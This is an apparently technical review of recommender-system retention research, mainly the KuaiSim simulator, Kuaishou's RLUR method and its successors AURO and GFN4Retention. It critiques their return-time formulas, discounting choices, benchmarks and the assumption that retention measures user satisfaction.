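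The logs do not seem to have determined session length either. Zhao and colleagues also ran KuaiSim on MovieLens 1M, a collection of about a million film ratings, treating ratings above 3 as likes and the rest as dislikes. In the processed data, a session contains about 60 ratings on MovieLens and about six interactions on KuaiRand. (The KuaiRand data cover only a small pool of videos, so people will have watched more than that on a typical day.) Despite this tenfold difference, simulated sessions lasted 13.5 to 13.7 requests on MovieLens and 14.0 to 15.0 on KuaiRand. Their length depends largely on the starting temper and the rule for reducing it.

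### The chance of returning the next day

Lines 9 to 12 deal with returning. With the constants from the appendix, the formula is

p = b_u + 0.5r + 0.75b

where p is the probability of returning the next day, b_u is a personal term that a neural network calculates from the user's state, r is the immediate reward and b is a constant that is the same for everyone. If the user has left, the simulator draws the return time from a geometric distribution with this p. As in the simulator that Cai and colleagues had built earlier, the return time cannot exceed 10 days.

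The personal term, b_u, is meant to capture how active each user is, since some people open the app every day and others every few weeks. Zhao and colleagues describe training on individual records only for the feedback module, and they do not explain how the network that produces b_u learns which users are active. They tuned b to match simulated return times to the overall distribution in the logs, but they do not report its value.

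Because r is the reward at the current request, only the last slate of a session enters the formula directly. Suppose b_u + 0.75b is 0.2 for two users when they leave. The first gets 18 slates with a reward of 1 and then one with a reward of 0. Under the reconstructed temper rule, this user leaves after 19 requests and has a 20% chance of returning the next day. The second gets nine slates with a reward of 0 and then one with a reward of 1, leaves after ten requests, and has a 70% chance of returning the next day.

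The earlier slates could still have an effect through b_u, because the user's state includes the history. A network trained on real return times might learn that people come back sooner after a good session. But Zhao and colleagues describe b_u only as reflecting differences in activity, and the formula doesn't ensure that a good session raises b_u.

The last slate is also unrepresentative, because poor slates use up more temper and so are more likely than good ones to end the session. A policy can see the user's reactions, so it could in principle keep track of temper and save its best videos for when the user is about to leave. In the RecSim environments, the best way to finish a session was with a run of chocolate, because nothing after the session counted. KuaiSim rewards a strong finish, but it gives the policy less reason to make the middle of the session good, except to prolong it.

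A simple fix would be to average the reward over the session. The two users above would then differ in the expected direction, with average rewards of 0.95 and 0.1. This would not solve the problem of dividing credit among the videos, but the simulated return time would at least depend on all of them.

### Probabilities above 1

The sum in line 11 can exceed 1, even though p is a probability. With the appendix's reward, a final slate that earns 2 points contributes 1 to p before the simulator adds the other two terms, and one that earns the maximum of 6 contributes 3. A slate of disliked videos contributes −0.5, which could make p negative for an inactive user.

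Such cases are probably uncommon, since the average rewards in the whole-session benchmark would contribute only 0.30 to 0.34 to p. But reinforcement learning favors whatever raises the reward most, so a trained policy may reach extremes that an ordinary one rarely would, and Algorithm 1 doesn't keep p within bounds. The reward that Wang and colleagues describe would reduce the problem, because the last slate could then contribute only between −0.1 and 0.5.

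Any working version has to limit p, and how it does so affects what a policy learns. If the program replaces every value above 1 with 1, users with a high personal term soon reach 1, and better recommendations can't raise their p any further. If it instead passes the sum through an S-shaped function, every improvement has some effect, but 0.5 is no longer the amount that a point of reward adds to p. A researcher who compares two retention methods in KuaiSim should therefore report how the program limits p.

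*Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024), which uses KuaiSim to test a retention method, describes the return module as giving a multinomial distribution over days, with a separate probability for each possible day. A geometric distribution with a limit of 10 days fits that description, so both accounts can be right. But the description adds a little uncertainty about the distribution's shape, because a multinomial can take any shape, including one with a peak after a week, and a geometric distribution always makes the first day the most likely.

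### What the ten-day limit does

Zhao and colleagues limited absences to 10 days because almost no one in their data came back later than that. They also remark that less active users may return only after several weeks, but their simulator cannot represent such users. The filter that removed light users from KuaiRand may help explain why long absences are so rare in the data.

The 10-day limit also reduces the extra weight that infrequent users get when a policy tries to shorten the average return time. A program can impose the limit by counting every longer absence as 10 days, or by redrawing until the return time is 10 days or less.

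| Treatment of longer absences | Mean as p rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | Mean as p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | Ratio of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 → 5 days | 2 → 1.67 days | 15 |
| Count as 10 days | 6.51 → 4.46 days | 2.00 → 1.67 days | 6.2 |
| Draw again | 4.65 → 3.80 days | 1.99 → 1.67 days | 2.6 |

Infrequent users have the most weight in every row, but the size of the difference depends on a programming detail that the formula does not specify. Drawing again has a particularly large effect because it discards the long absences that distinguish infrequent users.

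The formula adds 0.5r to every user's p, so an extra 0.2 points of reward on the last slate raises p by 0.1 for frequent and infrequent users alike. If both groups are equally easy to please, a policy that minimizes average return time should focus on infrequent users. When the goal is to maximize next-day retention, there is no reason to favor either group, because the same rise in p adds the same amount to retention.

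A policy can therefore do better than another on one measure and worse on the other. Suppose half of the users have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.1. Policy A raises p to 0.65 in the first group, policy B raises it to 0.2 in the second, and each leaves the other group unchanged. Policy A has higher next-day retention (37.5% against 35%), but policy B has a shorter average return time (3.2 days against 4.0, if absences over 10 days count as 10).

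These averages weight each user equally, which suits KuaiSim because every simulated user has the same number of sessions. On a real service, averaging over all the sessions in a month counts frequent users many more times than infrequent ones. The infrequent users then lose much of their extra weight, so a policy that looks best in the simulator may not look best in the company's statistics.

### Habit, churn and the meaning of a day

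Users in KuaiSim always return within 10 days, however bad the recommendations, so one terrible session can delay a user's return by only a few days. This could make risky policies look better than they are. If a type of video pleased most people but drove a few away permanently, KuaiSim would record the satisfaction but treat the departures as short breaks.

The rule also leaves out habit. The personal term can change as the history grows, but nothing in the rule makes p rise with the number of past visits or keeps it high after the videos get worse. Someone who opens the app automatically every morning would be represented only by a high b_u. A bad slate would still lower their chance of returning by as much as anyone else's, whereas a real habit would soften the effect.

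KuaiSim counts each calendar day as one session, which creates a mismatch between its leave and return modules. The leave module represents someone closing the app after about 15 requests, but the return module then keeps that person away until at least the next day. Real users often reopen an app an hour after closing it, and many habitual visits are probably of this kind. KuaiSim can't represent these visits, so a policy that doubled how often people checked the app each day would leave the return time unchanged.

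The evidence for the geometric distribution is also weaker than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues found the pattern in all users together. If users have different values of p, as the personal term implies, the combined pattern cannot be exactly geometric. It could look close to geometric either because most people in the data have a similar p or because the plot is too coarse to show the difference. The selection of heavy users would make the first explanation plausible.

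More importantly, a match to the overall distribution doesn't show whether good recommendations bring people back. The coefficient of 0.5 on the reward is a setting, and Zhao and colleagues present the link between reward and return as an assumption. If the true coefficient were 0.05, they could raise b and still get roughly the same distribution of return times. A policy trained to bring people back would then have a tenth as much influence on p, and the plot would not show the difference.

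The random insertions in KuaiRand could be used to test this assumption. Chance decided which lists got a random video, so two people who made the same number of requests on the same day may have seen different numbers of random videos. If random videos are less appealing than the ones they replaced, and if better slates shorten absences, people who saw more random videos should have come back slightly later. Replacing one video is a small change, so the effect might be undetectable even with more than a million insertions, but the test would at least give the coefficient some basis in observed behavior.

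### Tests that stop before the user returns

Zhao and colleagues support the claim that KuaiSim is realistic by comparing it with four other simulators, which they rebuilt on the KuaiRand data. For each one, they measured how well it predicted clicks. They also trained a policy with DDPG and recorded the reward and depth.

| Simulator | Click AUC | Average reward | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiSim | 0.7234 | 0.679 | 14.86 |
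| RL4RS | 0.6929 | 0.640 | 14.39 |
| Virtual-Taobao | 0.6866 | 0.646 | 14.45 |
| RecSim | 0.6842 | 0.588 | 14.05 |
| RecoGym | 0.6729 | 0.535 | 13.55 |

The AUC is the chance that the simulator gives a randomly chosen clicked video a higher click probability than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Measured against recorded behaviour, KuaiSim ranks such a pair correctly about 72% of the time, a modest advantage over the others' 67% to 69%.

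A simulator can have a good AUC even if its click probabilities are wrong, because AUC depends only on their order. If it halved every click probability, its AUC would stay the same, but rewards would fall, sessions would become shorter and users would take longer to return. The size of the probabilities therefore matters at least as much in KuaiSim as their order.

The reward and depth figures are much weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues take them to show that KuaiSim matches the real environment and so trains better policies, but they do not say what environment they tested each policy in. If they tested each policy in the simulator it was trained in, a higher reward may only mean that KuaiSim's simulated users click more readily. If they tested all the policies in KuaiSim, the one trained there had an advantage. Only a test with real users, or with data that favours none of the simulators,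 could show which simulator trains the best policy.

An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Exploration and Regularization of the Latent Action Space in Recommendation* (2023), took more care on this point. The paper, which introduced HAC, trained policies in a simulated environment built from the first 80% of the records and evaluated them in another built from all the records. This makes it harder for a policy to score well by exploiting the quirks of one trained model, though the two environments share a design and most of their data.

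That paper also compares reinforcement learning methods with a model trained only to predict immediate reactions from the logs. On KuaiRand, the prediction model received a total reward of 14.4 per session, more than A2C, DDPG or TD3, which received between 11.4 and 12.5. Only HAC did better, with 14.8. Wang and colleagues, using a similar simulator, found instead that A2C, DDPG and HAC all beat their prediction model on KuaiRand. KuaiSim's whole-session benchmark compares reinforcement learning methods only with each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them gained by planning ahead.

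The whole-session results suggest another weakness. On average, the four policies showed between 21 and 36 different videos in a batch, out of more than 7,500. If a batch held 64 users, as it did in training, the policies were showing much the same videos to everyone. The cause may be the policies, which can settle on a few safe choices, or it may be the simulated users. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (Si and Wei, 2026) used a version of KuaiSim with an altered leave module and found that clicks varied little from user to user, while likes depended more on individual tastes. If everyone clicks on the same things, a policy can earn a high reward without learning anything about individual users.

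None of these tests involves the return module. The AUC concerns clicks, and every whole-session run stops when the user leaves, so changing the formula for p would not change any figure in the two comparisons. KuaiSim's cross-session benchmark does use the module, and RLUR, the retention method from Cai and colleagues, has the shortest average return time there. But that benchmark assumes the module is right in order to compare policies.

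To test the module itself, researchers would need to run it on real sessions from people it was not tuned on and compare its predictions with when those people came back. They could then remove the reward from the formula and see whether the predictions got worse. If they did not, the reward would add nothing to the predictions beyond the user's usual level of activity. Even if they did, the reward might not be what makes people return sooner, since people who are in the mood for videos may both click more today and come back sooner tomorrow.

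One experiment by Zhao and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about small differences in return time. They varied the maximum session length while training a policy with TD3. The average return time was about 2.0 days at a maximum of 20 requests, but between 2.2 and 2.3 days at every other value they tried, both shorter and longer. The formula for p does not contain the session length, so this gap must come from what the policy learned, from changes in b_u or from chance. It is larger than the 0.14 days between the best and worst methods in the cross-session benchmark.

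## RLUR at Kuaishou: return time as the training signal

Cai and colleagues developed RLUR (Reinforcement Learning for User Retention) to make Kuaishou's users come back sooner. Other models predict how a user would react to each candidate video, and RLUR sets how much weight each kind of predicted reaction gets in the ranking. It learns these weights from how long real users stayed away after earlier sessions. Cai and colleagues tested it in a simulator and on live traffic, and Kuaishou then launched it throughout the app.

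### Eight weights on predicted reactions

At each request, eight models score every candidate video. They predict watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, forwards, comments and visits to a personal page. RLUR's action is a list of eight weights, a₁ to a₈, each between 0 and 4. A video's ranking score is

score = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₈x₈

where x₁ to x₈ are the eight predictions for that video. The app shows the six videos with the highest scores.

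For example, a comedy clip might have a long-view prediction of 0.6 and a follow prediction of 0.01, while a cookery lesson has 0.4 and 0.08. If only these two predictions count and both weights are 1, the clip scores higher, 0.61 to 0.48. Raising the follow weight to 4 puts the lesson ahead, 0.72 to 0.64.

RLUR can make this kind of adjustment at every request. Its policy takes in the user's age, gender and location, statistics on past reactions, the videos and reactions from the last three requests, the context of the current request and the features of the candidate videos. It outputs a mean and a variance for the weights. The system then draws the weights at random from the normal distribution they define, which lets it keep trying slightly different mixtures.

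This design limits what RLUR can learn about bringing people back. None of the eight models predicts whether a user will dislike a video or will be glad to have watched it. If people return because of a quality that the eight predictions miss, RLUR has no weight it can raise to favor that quality.

### A cost that arrives when the user does

Cai and colleagues charge the return time after session i, written T(sᵢ), as a cost at the session's last request, and every earlier request costs nothing. The policy should minimize

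T(s₁) + γT(s₂) + γ²T(s₃) + …

with γ = 0.95 in the live system, the value that worked best there. The discount applies once per session, however many requests the session contains.

Discounting at every request would give later sessions almost no weight. If each session has twelve requests, a return time ten sessions ahead keeps 60% of its weight when the discount applies between sessions, but would keep only about 0.2% if it applied at each request. Cai and colleagues do not mention it, but discounting at each request would also mean that a policy could improve its score just by making the session longer. The policy tries to minimize return time, and each extra request before the user leaves would shrink that return time's discounted value.

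To connect the cost to earlier requests, RLUR trains a critic, a neural network that estimates the total future cost of using given weights in a given state. After each request, the training process moves the critic's estimate towards a target:

target = cost at this request + discount × estimate at the next request

The discount is 1 within a session and 0.95 at its last request.

For the user who made twelve requests on Monday and returned 48 hours later, on Wednesday, the target at the twelfth request is 48 plus 0.95 times the critic's estimate for Wednesday's first request. At the other eleven, the target is the critic's estimate for the next request. If the critic's estimate of total discounted return time is 900 hours for the fifth set of weights, but 880 after the user has reacted to them, training lowers the estimate for such weights. Over many sessions, these updates carry information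 about return times back from the last request to the first.

The system records a return time only when the user comes back, and Cai and colleagues describe no rule for users who never do. Without a rule, the sessions that drove people away for good would be missing from the training data. This is a problem of censored observations, and the missing outcomes are the ones a retention method is most meant to prevent.

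### Rewards for watching and for novelty

Return time provides little training signal because it comes only once per session, so RLUR has another critic for rewards that arrive at every request. This immediate reward is the seconds the user spends watching the six videos plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. Someone who watches each video for 20 seconds and likes one of them produces a reward of 121. A like is therefore worth as much as one more second of watching, and a dislike does not count.

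Cai and colleagues justify this reward by saying that immediate feedback correlates with return time, though they give no figure for the correlation. They present the reward as a guide towards retention, but it also makes watch time a goal in itself, because it rewards the policy for watch time whether or not the user comes back sooner.

RLUR adds a novelty bonus to encourage exploration, using Random Network Distillation. This technique starts with two neural networks that have the same structure but different random weights. One stays fixed, and the other learns to reproduce its output from users' behavior histories. The second network becomes accurate on common histories but stays inaccurate on rare ones, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar a history is. The bonus rewards situations that are new to the algorithm, even if the user sees nothing new.

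The policy then minimizes

λ_T × Q_T − λ_I × Q_I

where Q_T is the estimated future return-time cost and Q_I is the estimated future sum of immediate rewards and novelty bonuses. Both weights, λ_T and λ_I, are 1.0. Keeping the critics separate prevents the frequent immediate rewards from interfering with the estimate of return time.

### Comparing people with what one would expect of them

Raw return times reflect people's routines much more than any particular set of recommendations. RLUR therefore divides each return time by a predicted one. To make the prediction, Cai and colleagues first find c, the 60th percentile of all return times. They then train a classifier to estimate q, the probability that a user will return in less than c after a given session.

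They turn this probability into a number of hours with Markov's inequality. A user who stays away for at least c contributes at least c to the average, and nobody contributes less than zero, so

expected return time ≥ (1 − q) × c

RLUR uses the right-hand side as its predicted return time. The cost it charges is

actual return time / ((1 − q) × c), limited to at most 3

If c is 12 hours and the classifier gives a user a 10% chance of returning sooner, the prediction is 10.8 hours. An actual gap of 10.8 hours then gets a penalty of 1, and a gap of 21.6 hours gets a penalty of 2.

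The cap keeps unusually long absences from dominating the training, but it also erases differences that matter. This user's penalty reaches the cap of 3 after 32.4 hours, so a weekend, a month and a year away all receive the same penalty.

The bound is also loose, and loosest for the most regular users. As the classifier's confidence in a quick return rises, q approaches 1 and the predicted return time approaches zero, so even a prompt return can hit the cap. A better classifier could therefore give RLUR less training signal from these users.

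The effect of dividing by the classifier's prediction also depends on the classifier's inputs, which Cai and colleagues do not specify. If the inputs cover only who the user is and how often they normally visit, the division removes differences between people and leaves the effect of the recommendations. If the inputs also include how the session went, the classifier will predict a quick return after a good session, and the division will cancel some of the effect that the policy is supposed to learn.

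Another difficulty is that frequent users supply most of the data. A thousand people who open the app eight times a day produce 8,000 sessions a day, while a thousand who open it every other day produce 500. A single policy trained on both groups would get 94% of its data from the frequent users. RLUR therefore has one policy for highly active users and another for less active ones, although the two appear to share the same critics.

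### Staying close to the data

Because return times arrive late, the policy learns from sessions generated by an older version of itself, and training can become unstable if the two versions differ greatly. A common remedy is to penalize the new policy for departing from the old one, but Cai and colleagues found that this either failed to stabilize training or slowed learning too much.

Their alternative, soft regularization, is to give less weight to samples on which the two policies differ most. If p is the probability density that the current policy assigns to the recorded weights and p_b is the density under the policy that produced them, the printed formula multiplies the training loss by

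exp(max{1.5 × (log p − log p_b), 0})

This factor is never less than 1, so it can't do what the text describes. When the current policy makes the recorded weights twice as likely as the old policy did, the factor multiplies the loss by 2.83. With a minus sign in the exponent, it would multiply the loss by 0.35, which fits the description.

The printed version makes some sense if training also adjusts the policy to make the factor itself smaller. The factor then discourages departures from the old policy, but only while the loss is positive. RLUR's loss is return-time cost minus immediate reward, so it may well be negative, and the same factor would then push the policy further from its data. If a reimplementation of RLUR trains unstably, the sign is worth checking before blaming the method.

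### Forty minutes a day, in one piece or eight

Cai and colleagues treat shorter return times, more frequent visits and higher retention as much the same goal, but these measures can differ. For example, an evening viewer and a frequent checker might each spend 40 minutes a day on the app. The evening viewer watches in one session, while the frequent checker watches for five minutes at a time, eight times a day at even intervals. Both come back every day, so their daily retention is the same, but the frequent checker visits more often and has shorter return times.

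The evening viewer's return time is 24 hours minus 40 minutes, or 23.33 hours. The frequent checker's is three hours minus five minutes, or 2.92 hours. If these patterns continue indefinitely, each user's discounted sum of return times is the return time divided by 1 − 0.95, or 20 times the return time.

| | Evening viewer | Frequent checker |
|---|---|---|
| Use per day | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
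| Return time | 23.33 hours | 2.92 hours |
| Total time away per day | 23.33 hours | 23.33 hours |
| Next-day retention | 100% | 100% |
| Cost with γ = 0.95 per session | 467 | 58 |
| Cost with γ = 0.95 per day | 467 | 456 |

The raw objective is much lower, and therefore better, for the frequent checker than for the evening viewer, although both use the app for the same amount of time and return every day. A policy that turned evening viewers into frequent checkers would reduce the objective by seven eighths without increasing viewing time or the number of daily users.

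The preference comes almost entirely from discounting by session. Both people are away for 23.33 hours a day in total, but the frequent checker's absence is split into shorter gaps. With γ = 0.95, the objective mostly covers the next 20 or so sessions. Those take 20 days for the evening viewer and two and a half days for the frequent checker, so the objective includes much less of the frequent checker's time away. With discounting by calendar time, as in the YouTube test of SlateQ, the two people's discounted time away would be nearly equal, as the last row shows.

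The objective therefore measures how often people open the app, and Cai and colleagues equate a shorter cumulative return time with more frequent opens. They also say that this frequency corresponds directly to retention, but that doesn't hold for people who already open the app every day.

### What normalization does to the preference

The figures 467 and 58 are for raw return times, but RLUR trains on normalized ones. Suppose c is 12 hours and the classifier gives the evening viewer a 10% chance of returning sooner than that. The frequent checker's result depends on how confident the classifier is.

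| User | Chance of return within 12 hours | Predicted return time | Normalized cost per session | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening viewer | 10% | 10.8 hours | 2.16 | 43 |
| Frequent checker | 80% | 2.4 hours | 1.22 | 24 |
| Frequent checker | 90% | 1.2 hours | 2.43 | 49 |
| Frequent checker | 95% | 0.6 hours | 3 (capped) | 60 |

An eightfold difference in penalty shrinks to less than twofold when the classifier gives the frequent checker an 80% chance of returning soon. Above about 89%, the frequent checker receives the larger penalty.

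RLUR's policy affects what each person does next rather than choosing between people, and normalization still rewards it for bringing the same person back sooner. If the evening viewer returns after 11.67 hours instead of 23.33, and the prediction stays at 10.8 hours, the normalized cost halves from 2.16 to 1.08.

The gain will fade if Kuaishou keeps retraining the classifier, because its predictions will adjust to the new pattern and the person's penalty will rise again, even though they visit just as often. RLUR would then reward forming a checking routine more than maintaining it. If the classifier never changed, the reward would continue for as long as the routine did.

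### What watch time does to it

Counting by session favors the frequent checker in the return-time critic but the evening viewer in the immediate-reward critic. Cai and colleagues describe the two critics' training as similar, which suggests that the immediate-reward critic also discounts only between sessions. The evening viewer watches for 2,400 seconds per session and the frequent checker for 300. Multiplying by 20 gives discounted totals of 48,000 and 6,000, before likes and other reactions.

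These totals are far larger than the return-time penalties. The cap of 3 keeps the discounted return-time penalty at or below 60. For the frequent checker, a 1% increase in watch time adds 60 to the total, as much as the penalty's entire range. With both weights at 1.0 and watch time in seconds, the published method comes close to simply maximizing watch time, and it favors one long session over eight short ones.

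If the critic instead discounts at every request, it favors neither pattern, because each request yields about the same watch time in both. Watch time would still far outweigh return time.

Kuaishou's engineers may well have rescaled the rewards before training, as engineers often do, but the paper does not mention it. Without the scale, nobody outside the company can tell how strongly RLUR favored frequent visits. The example does show that the stated objective favors frequent checking, and that two of the techniques meant to help optimize that objective can weaken or reverse this preference.

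### The simulator test

Before RLUR went live, Cai and colleagues tested it in a simulator built from KuaiRand, with modules for feedback, leaving and returning. They compared it with TD3, a general-purpose reinforcement learning method, and the cross-entropy method (CEM), which tries many sets of ranking weights, keeps the ones that score best and samples new ones near them. They trained each method until its performance settled and averaged its results over the last 50 training episodes.

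| Method | Return time (days) | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.036 | 0.587 |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 0.592 |
| RLUR, return-time critic only, γ = 0 | 2.001 | 0.596 |
| RLUR, return-time critic only, γ = 0.9 | 1.961 | 0.601 |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 0.618 |

Simulated users came back about three and a half hours sooner on average with RLUR than with CEM. Counting future sessions, by raising γ from 0 to 0.9, cut return time by 0.040 days. The remaining techniques together cut it by another 0.069 days, about half of the total gain over CEM. Cai and colleagues did not test these techniques one at a time, so the 0.069-day reduction could come mainly from the watch-time critic, the separate policies, or any of the others.

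Like KuaiSim, this simulator counts return times in whole days, so the evening viewer and the frequent checker would both score 1. On the live service, though, most returns happen within hours.

The cross-session benchmark that Zhao and colleagues published with KuaiSim is probably not an independent confirmation of the results from Cai and colleagues. It also covers CEM, TD3 and RLUR, and RLUR again comes first, but all six figures match the earlier ones to the third decimal place. Zhao and colleagues add standard deviations, of 0.010 to 0.012 days for return time, and describe the results as averages over five sets of runs (an appendix says three). With that much variation between runs, a new experiment would be very unlikely to reproduce all six figures exactly.

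Both papers most likely report the same experiment. Five of the eight people who wrote the KuaiSim paper also worked on RLUR. The benchmark should therefore count as a second publication of the same result, with error bars, and not as a replication.

It also suggests that the simulator behind RLUR's scores was KuaiSim or an early version of it. If so, the test relied on KuaiSim's assumption that a better-received slate makes the user more likely to return the next day. Full RLUR trains partly on immediate reactions, so the simulator's design would have given it an advantage.

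Later researchers reran the methods, and RLUR again beat CEM and TD3, though the size of its lead depended a good deal on the set-up. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* tested them in KuaiSim and reported return times of 1.786 days for RLUR, 1.889 for CEM and 2.382 for TD3, which had previously done better than CEM. *AURO* (2023), which presents another retention method, used a modified KuaiSim in which RLUR scored 1.706 days and TD3 1.772. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs, which was over 0.1 days for each method.

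### The live test

Cai and colleagues randomly split users of the live app into two groups, one with RLUR and one with CEM. They left out TD3 because its training was unstable. After about 100 days, the differences between the groups had settled at the following levels.

| Measure | RLUR compared with CEM |
|---|---|
| App opens | +0.450% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Next-day retention | +0.053% |
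| Seventh-day retention | +0.063% |

These percentages are small, but Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users, according to *SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026), so a 0.2% gain across the whole app would mean about 800,000 more people each day. Cai and colleagues say that differences of 0.01% in retention and 0.1% in daily users are statistically significant at this scale, though they give no confidence intervals. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), which describes another system tested at Kuaishou, also calls a retention gain of 0.02% highly significant.

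Daily users can rise by a larger percentage than retention because each extra user who returns tomorrow is also likely to return the day after. Suppose half of all users are active on a given day and 85% of them return the next day. To keep the total steady, 15% of the absent users must come back each day. If next-day retention rises by 0.053%, from 85% to 85.045%, the number of daily users eventually rises by about 0.15%.

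App opens rose more than twice as much as daily users. People who used the app on a given day opened it about 0.25% more often if the figure for opens covers everyone in the group, or 0.45% more often if it is already an average per active user. Either way, part of the effect came from people who were already using the app that day opening it more times, which the raw objective favors.

Cai and colleagues do not report watch time or session length for the live test, so it is unclear whether these people also watched more or only spread the same watching over more visits. Kuaishou does measure such things, and *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) gives changes in watch time and total time in the app for a later recommender there.

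The timing of the gains is also a little puzzling. App opens rose steadily for 80 days while retention and daily users rose slowly, then all the measures climbed sharply between day 80 and day 100. Cai and colleagues take the rise in app opens as a sign that training was working, but do not explain why it sped up when it did. The jump might have come from a change to the system or an unusual period in the calendar, if RLUR coped with it better than CEM, but a gradual change in users' routines would not obviously produce something so sudden.

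### How much of the gain is due to return time?

RLUR differs from CEM in several ways. RLUR can adjust its weights to the user and the moment, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe CEM as a static method that cannot. Cai and colleagues don't say what CEM maximized in the live test. Some of RLUR's advantage may therefore come from personalized weights, which could have helped even if the training signal had been watch time alone. A cleaner test would run RLUR with and without the return-time critic and keep everything else the same.

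The live test for *AURO* offers some evidence on RLUR's special techniques. It ran for two weeks on a short-video platform, with about 25 million daily active users in the experiment and RLUR as the baseline. TD3's retention over seven days was 0.004% higher than RLUR's, with an uncertainty of about 0.015%, so the test found no difference in retention between them. For comparison, RLUR's lead over CEM in seventh-day retention had been 0.063%. TD3 had a higher click rate than RLUR, but people spent slightly less time in the app.

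A more standard reinforcement learning method therefore seems able to achieve most of whatever RLUR gained over CEM. Two weeks is short, though, given that RLUR's own results took 100 days to settle. The special techniques may also matter more for stable training than for final retention.

The simulator correctly ranked RLUR above CEM but greatly exaggerated the difference between them. RLUR's retention was 5.3% higher than CEM's in the simulator (0.618 against 0.587) and 0.053% higher on the live app, a hundredfold difference. A better-tuned CEM on the live service may explain some of this gap, but it would also be expected if recommendations affect KuaiSim's simulated users' decisions to return far more than they affect real people's.

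### The premise about satisfaction

Cai and colleagues call retention the ultimate goal and write that it "reflects user satisfaction". They cite three earlier works for this claim, but at least two of them do not establish it. *Returning is Believing* aims to increase return visits because people who come back click again. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* includes the desire to return in its definition of satisfaction, so no evidence about how people feel could count against the claim.

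Cai and colleagues also cite work on revisits at Google by Xu and colleagues, who are more careful. Xu and colleagues call revisiting one specific aspect of a better long-term experience and note that researchers are still working out how to define a good long-term experience.

Cai and colleagues show that RLUR increased app opens, daily users and retention, but they did not measure satisfaction in either the simulator test or the live test. They did not survey users or report dislikes or complaints, so the claim that users were more satisfied rests on the premise alone.

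The normalization and the separate policies are in some tension with that premise, because they exist to correct for the many things besides recommendations that affect when people return. These corrections make return time a better measure of the recommendations' effect, but they can't distinguish a recommendation that brings someone back sooner by being worthwhile from one that does so by strengthening a routine.

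Satisfaction is hard but possible to measure at this scale. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kuaishou system that asks some viewers whether they are satisfied with the current video. The question appears on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of viewers who see it answer, which leaves at most one answer per 10,000 views. Li and colleagues report the answers separately from retention, so a policy could do well on one and badly on the other.

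Zhou and colleagues, who work on Kuaishou's video search, take the premise further by building it into a satisfaction score. A search scores 0 if the user rephrases the query. Otherwise, half of the score depends on how soon the user searches again, compared with the 60th percentile of their own past gaps between searches, and the other half depends on whether they search the next day. Comparing users with their own history is fairer than using raw hours. But a user who finds exactly what they wanted, and so has no reason to search again that week, gets a score close to zero.

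## Later retention methods and the changes they made to KuaiSim

After KuaiSim's release, researchers at Kuaishou and partner universities used it to develop successors to RLUR. Two of these, AURO and GFN4Retention, cut simulated return times by 10% and 16% compared with RLUR. Other researchers used only the part of KuaiSim that covers a single session, and the rule for when a simulated user leaves varied between papers. In live tests, AURO and GFN4Retention raised retention by at most about 0.015%.

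### AURO: adapting when users change

The AURO paper begins by measuring how user behavior on a short-video platform changes over time. The average chance of returning the next day was as low as 70% one week and as high as 81% the next. People followed creators about twice as often on one day as on another. A policy that works well one week may therefore do badly the next.

Like RLUR, AURO chooses weights for predicted reactions. It also has a small network that condenses the user's state into a few numbers, which the policy and the critic receive as an extra input. To train this network, AURO takes 256 states, ranks them by the critic's estimate of future reward and divides them into four groups. It then minimizes, in outline,

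(squared distances from states to their group's average) − (squared distances between group averages)

States with similar prospects therefore get similar numbers. The reasoning is that almost any change in users makes an old policy perform worse, so a drop in estimated performance can reveal a change nobody described in advance.

Adapting also means trying new weights, and bad ones may annoy users. AURO generates six candidate sets of weights, each a little further in the direction that most quickly raises an optimistic estimate of value. It then uses the candidate with the highest average estimate.

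The reward is −0.1 × return time in days at the last request of a session, and zero at every other request. As written in *AURO*, the objective discounts this reward at each request, with γ = 0.9. Discounted to the first request, the penalty for a two-day absence is 0.077 after a session of ten requests and 0.027 after one of twenty. The policy can therefore improve its score simply by prolonging sessions. RLUR avoids this problem by discounting only between sessions.

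### AURO's results in an altered simulator

To imitate the drift, the AURO paper changes KuaiSim's probabilities of leaving and returning in every episode (here, a session), but it does not report by how much. It trains each method five times.

| Method | Return time (days) | Next-day return |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 1.858 | 0.715 |
| TD3 | 1.772 | 0.738 |
| OSPIA | 1.726 | 0.803 |
| RLUR | 1.706 | 0.765 |
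| AURO | 1.531 | 0.824 |
| AURO without its exploration method | 1.868 | 0.708 |
| AURO without the extra network | 1.803 | 0.732 |

Simulated users came back about four hours sooner with AURO than with RLUR. The scores come from step 20,000 of a 50,000-step training run, which probably favors AURO because RLUR converges more slowly. With OSPIA, another method for long-term engagement, users were clearly more likely to return the next day than with RLUR, but their average return time was slightly longer.

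AURO probably did not win by detecting the changes. The policy sees a user's profile and history, and neither would show during a session that the user is unusually unlikely to return after it. The real drift also lasted for days and affected many people at once, which gives a policy time to learn from it, while a new change in every session leaves almost no time. The extra network clearly helped, but perhaps by making the critic's estimates more accurate in general.

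A second test used film ratings from MovieLens, which contain no return times. AURO's designers assumed that return time depends on the rating and gave a five-star film a "retention reward" of 3, so the test measured only how well each method finds films people rate highly. AURO scored 1.798 and RLUR 1.784, a gap well within the variation between runs.

### GFN4Retention: spreading one reward over a session

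GFN4Retention addresses how to divide credit for one return among many recommendations. It uses a generative flow network, a model that builds something step by step and learns to produce each possible result with a probability proportional to its reward. Here each result is a whole session, so if one session has a reward of 2 and another has a reward of 1, the model should produce the first twice as often. Most reinforcement learning methods would learn to produce only the first, so GFN4Retention explores more.

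The model assigns a flow F to each state s and trains the flows to balance at every step:

F(sₜ) × P_F(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ) = F(sₜ₊₁) × P_B(sₜ | sₜ₊₁)

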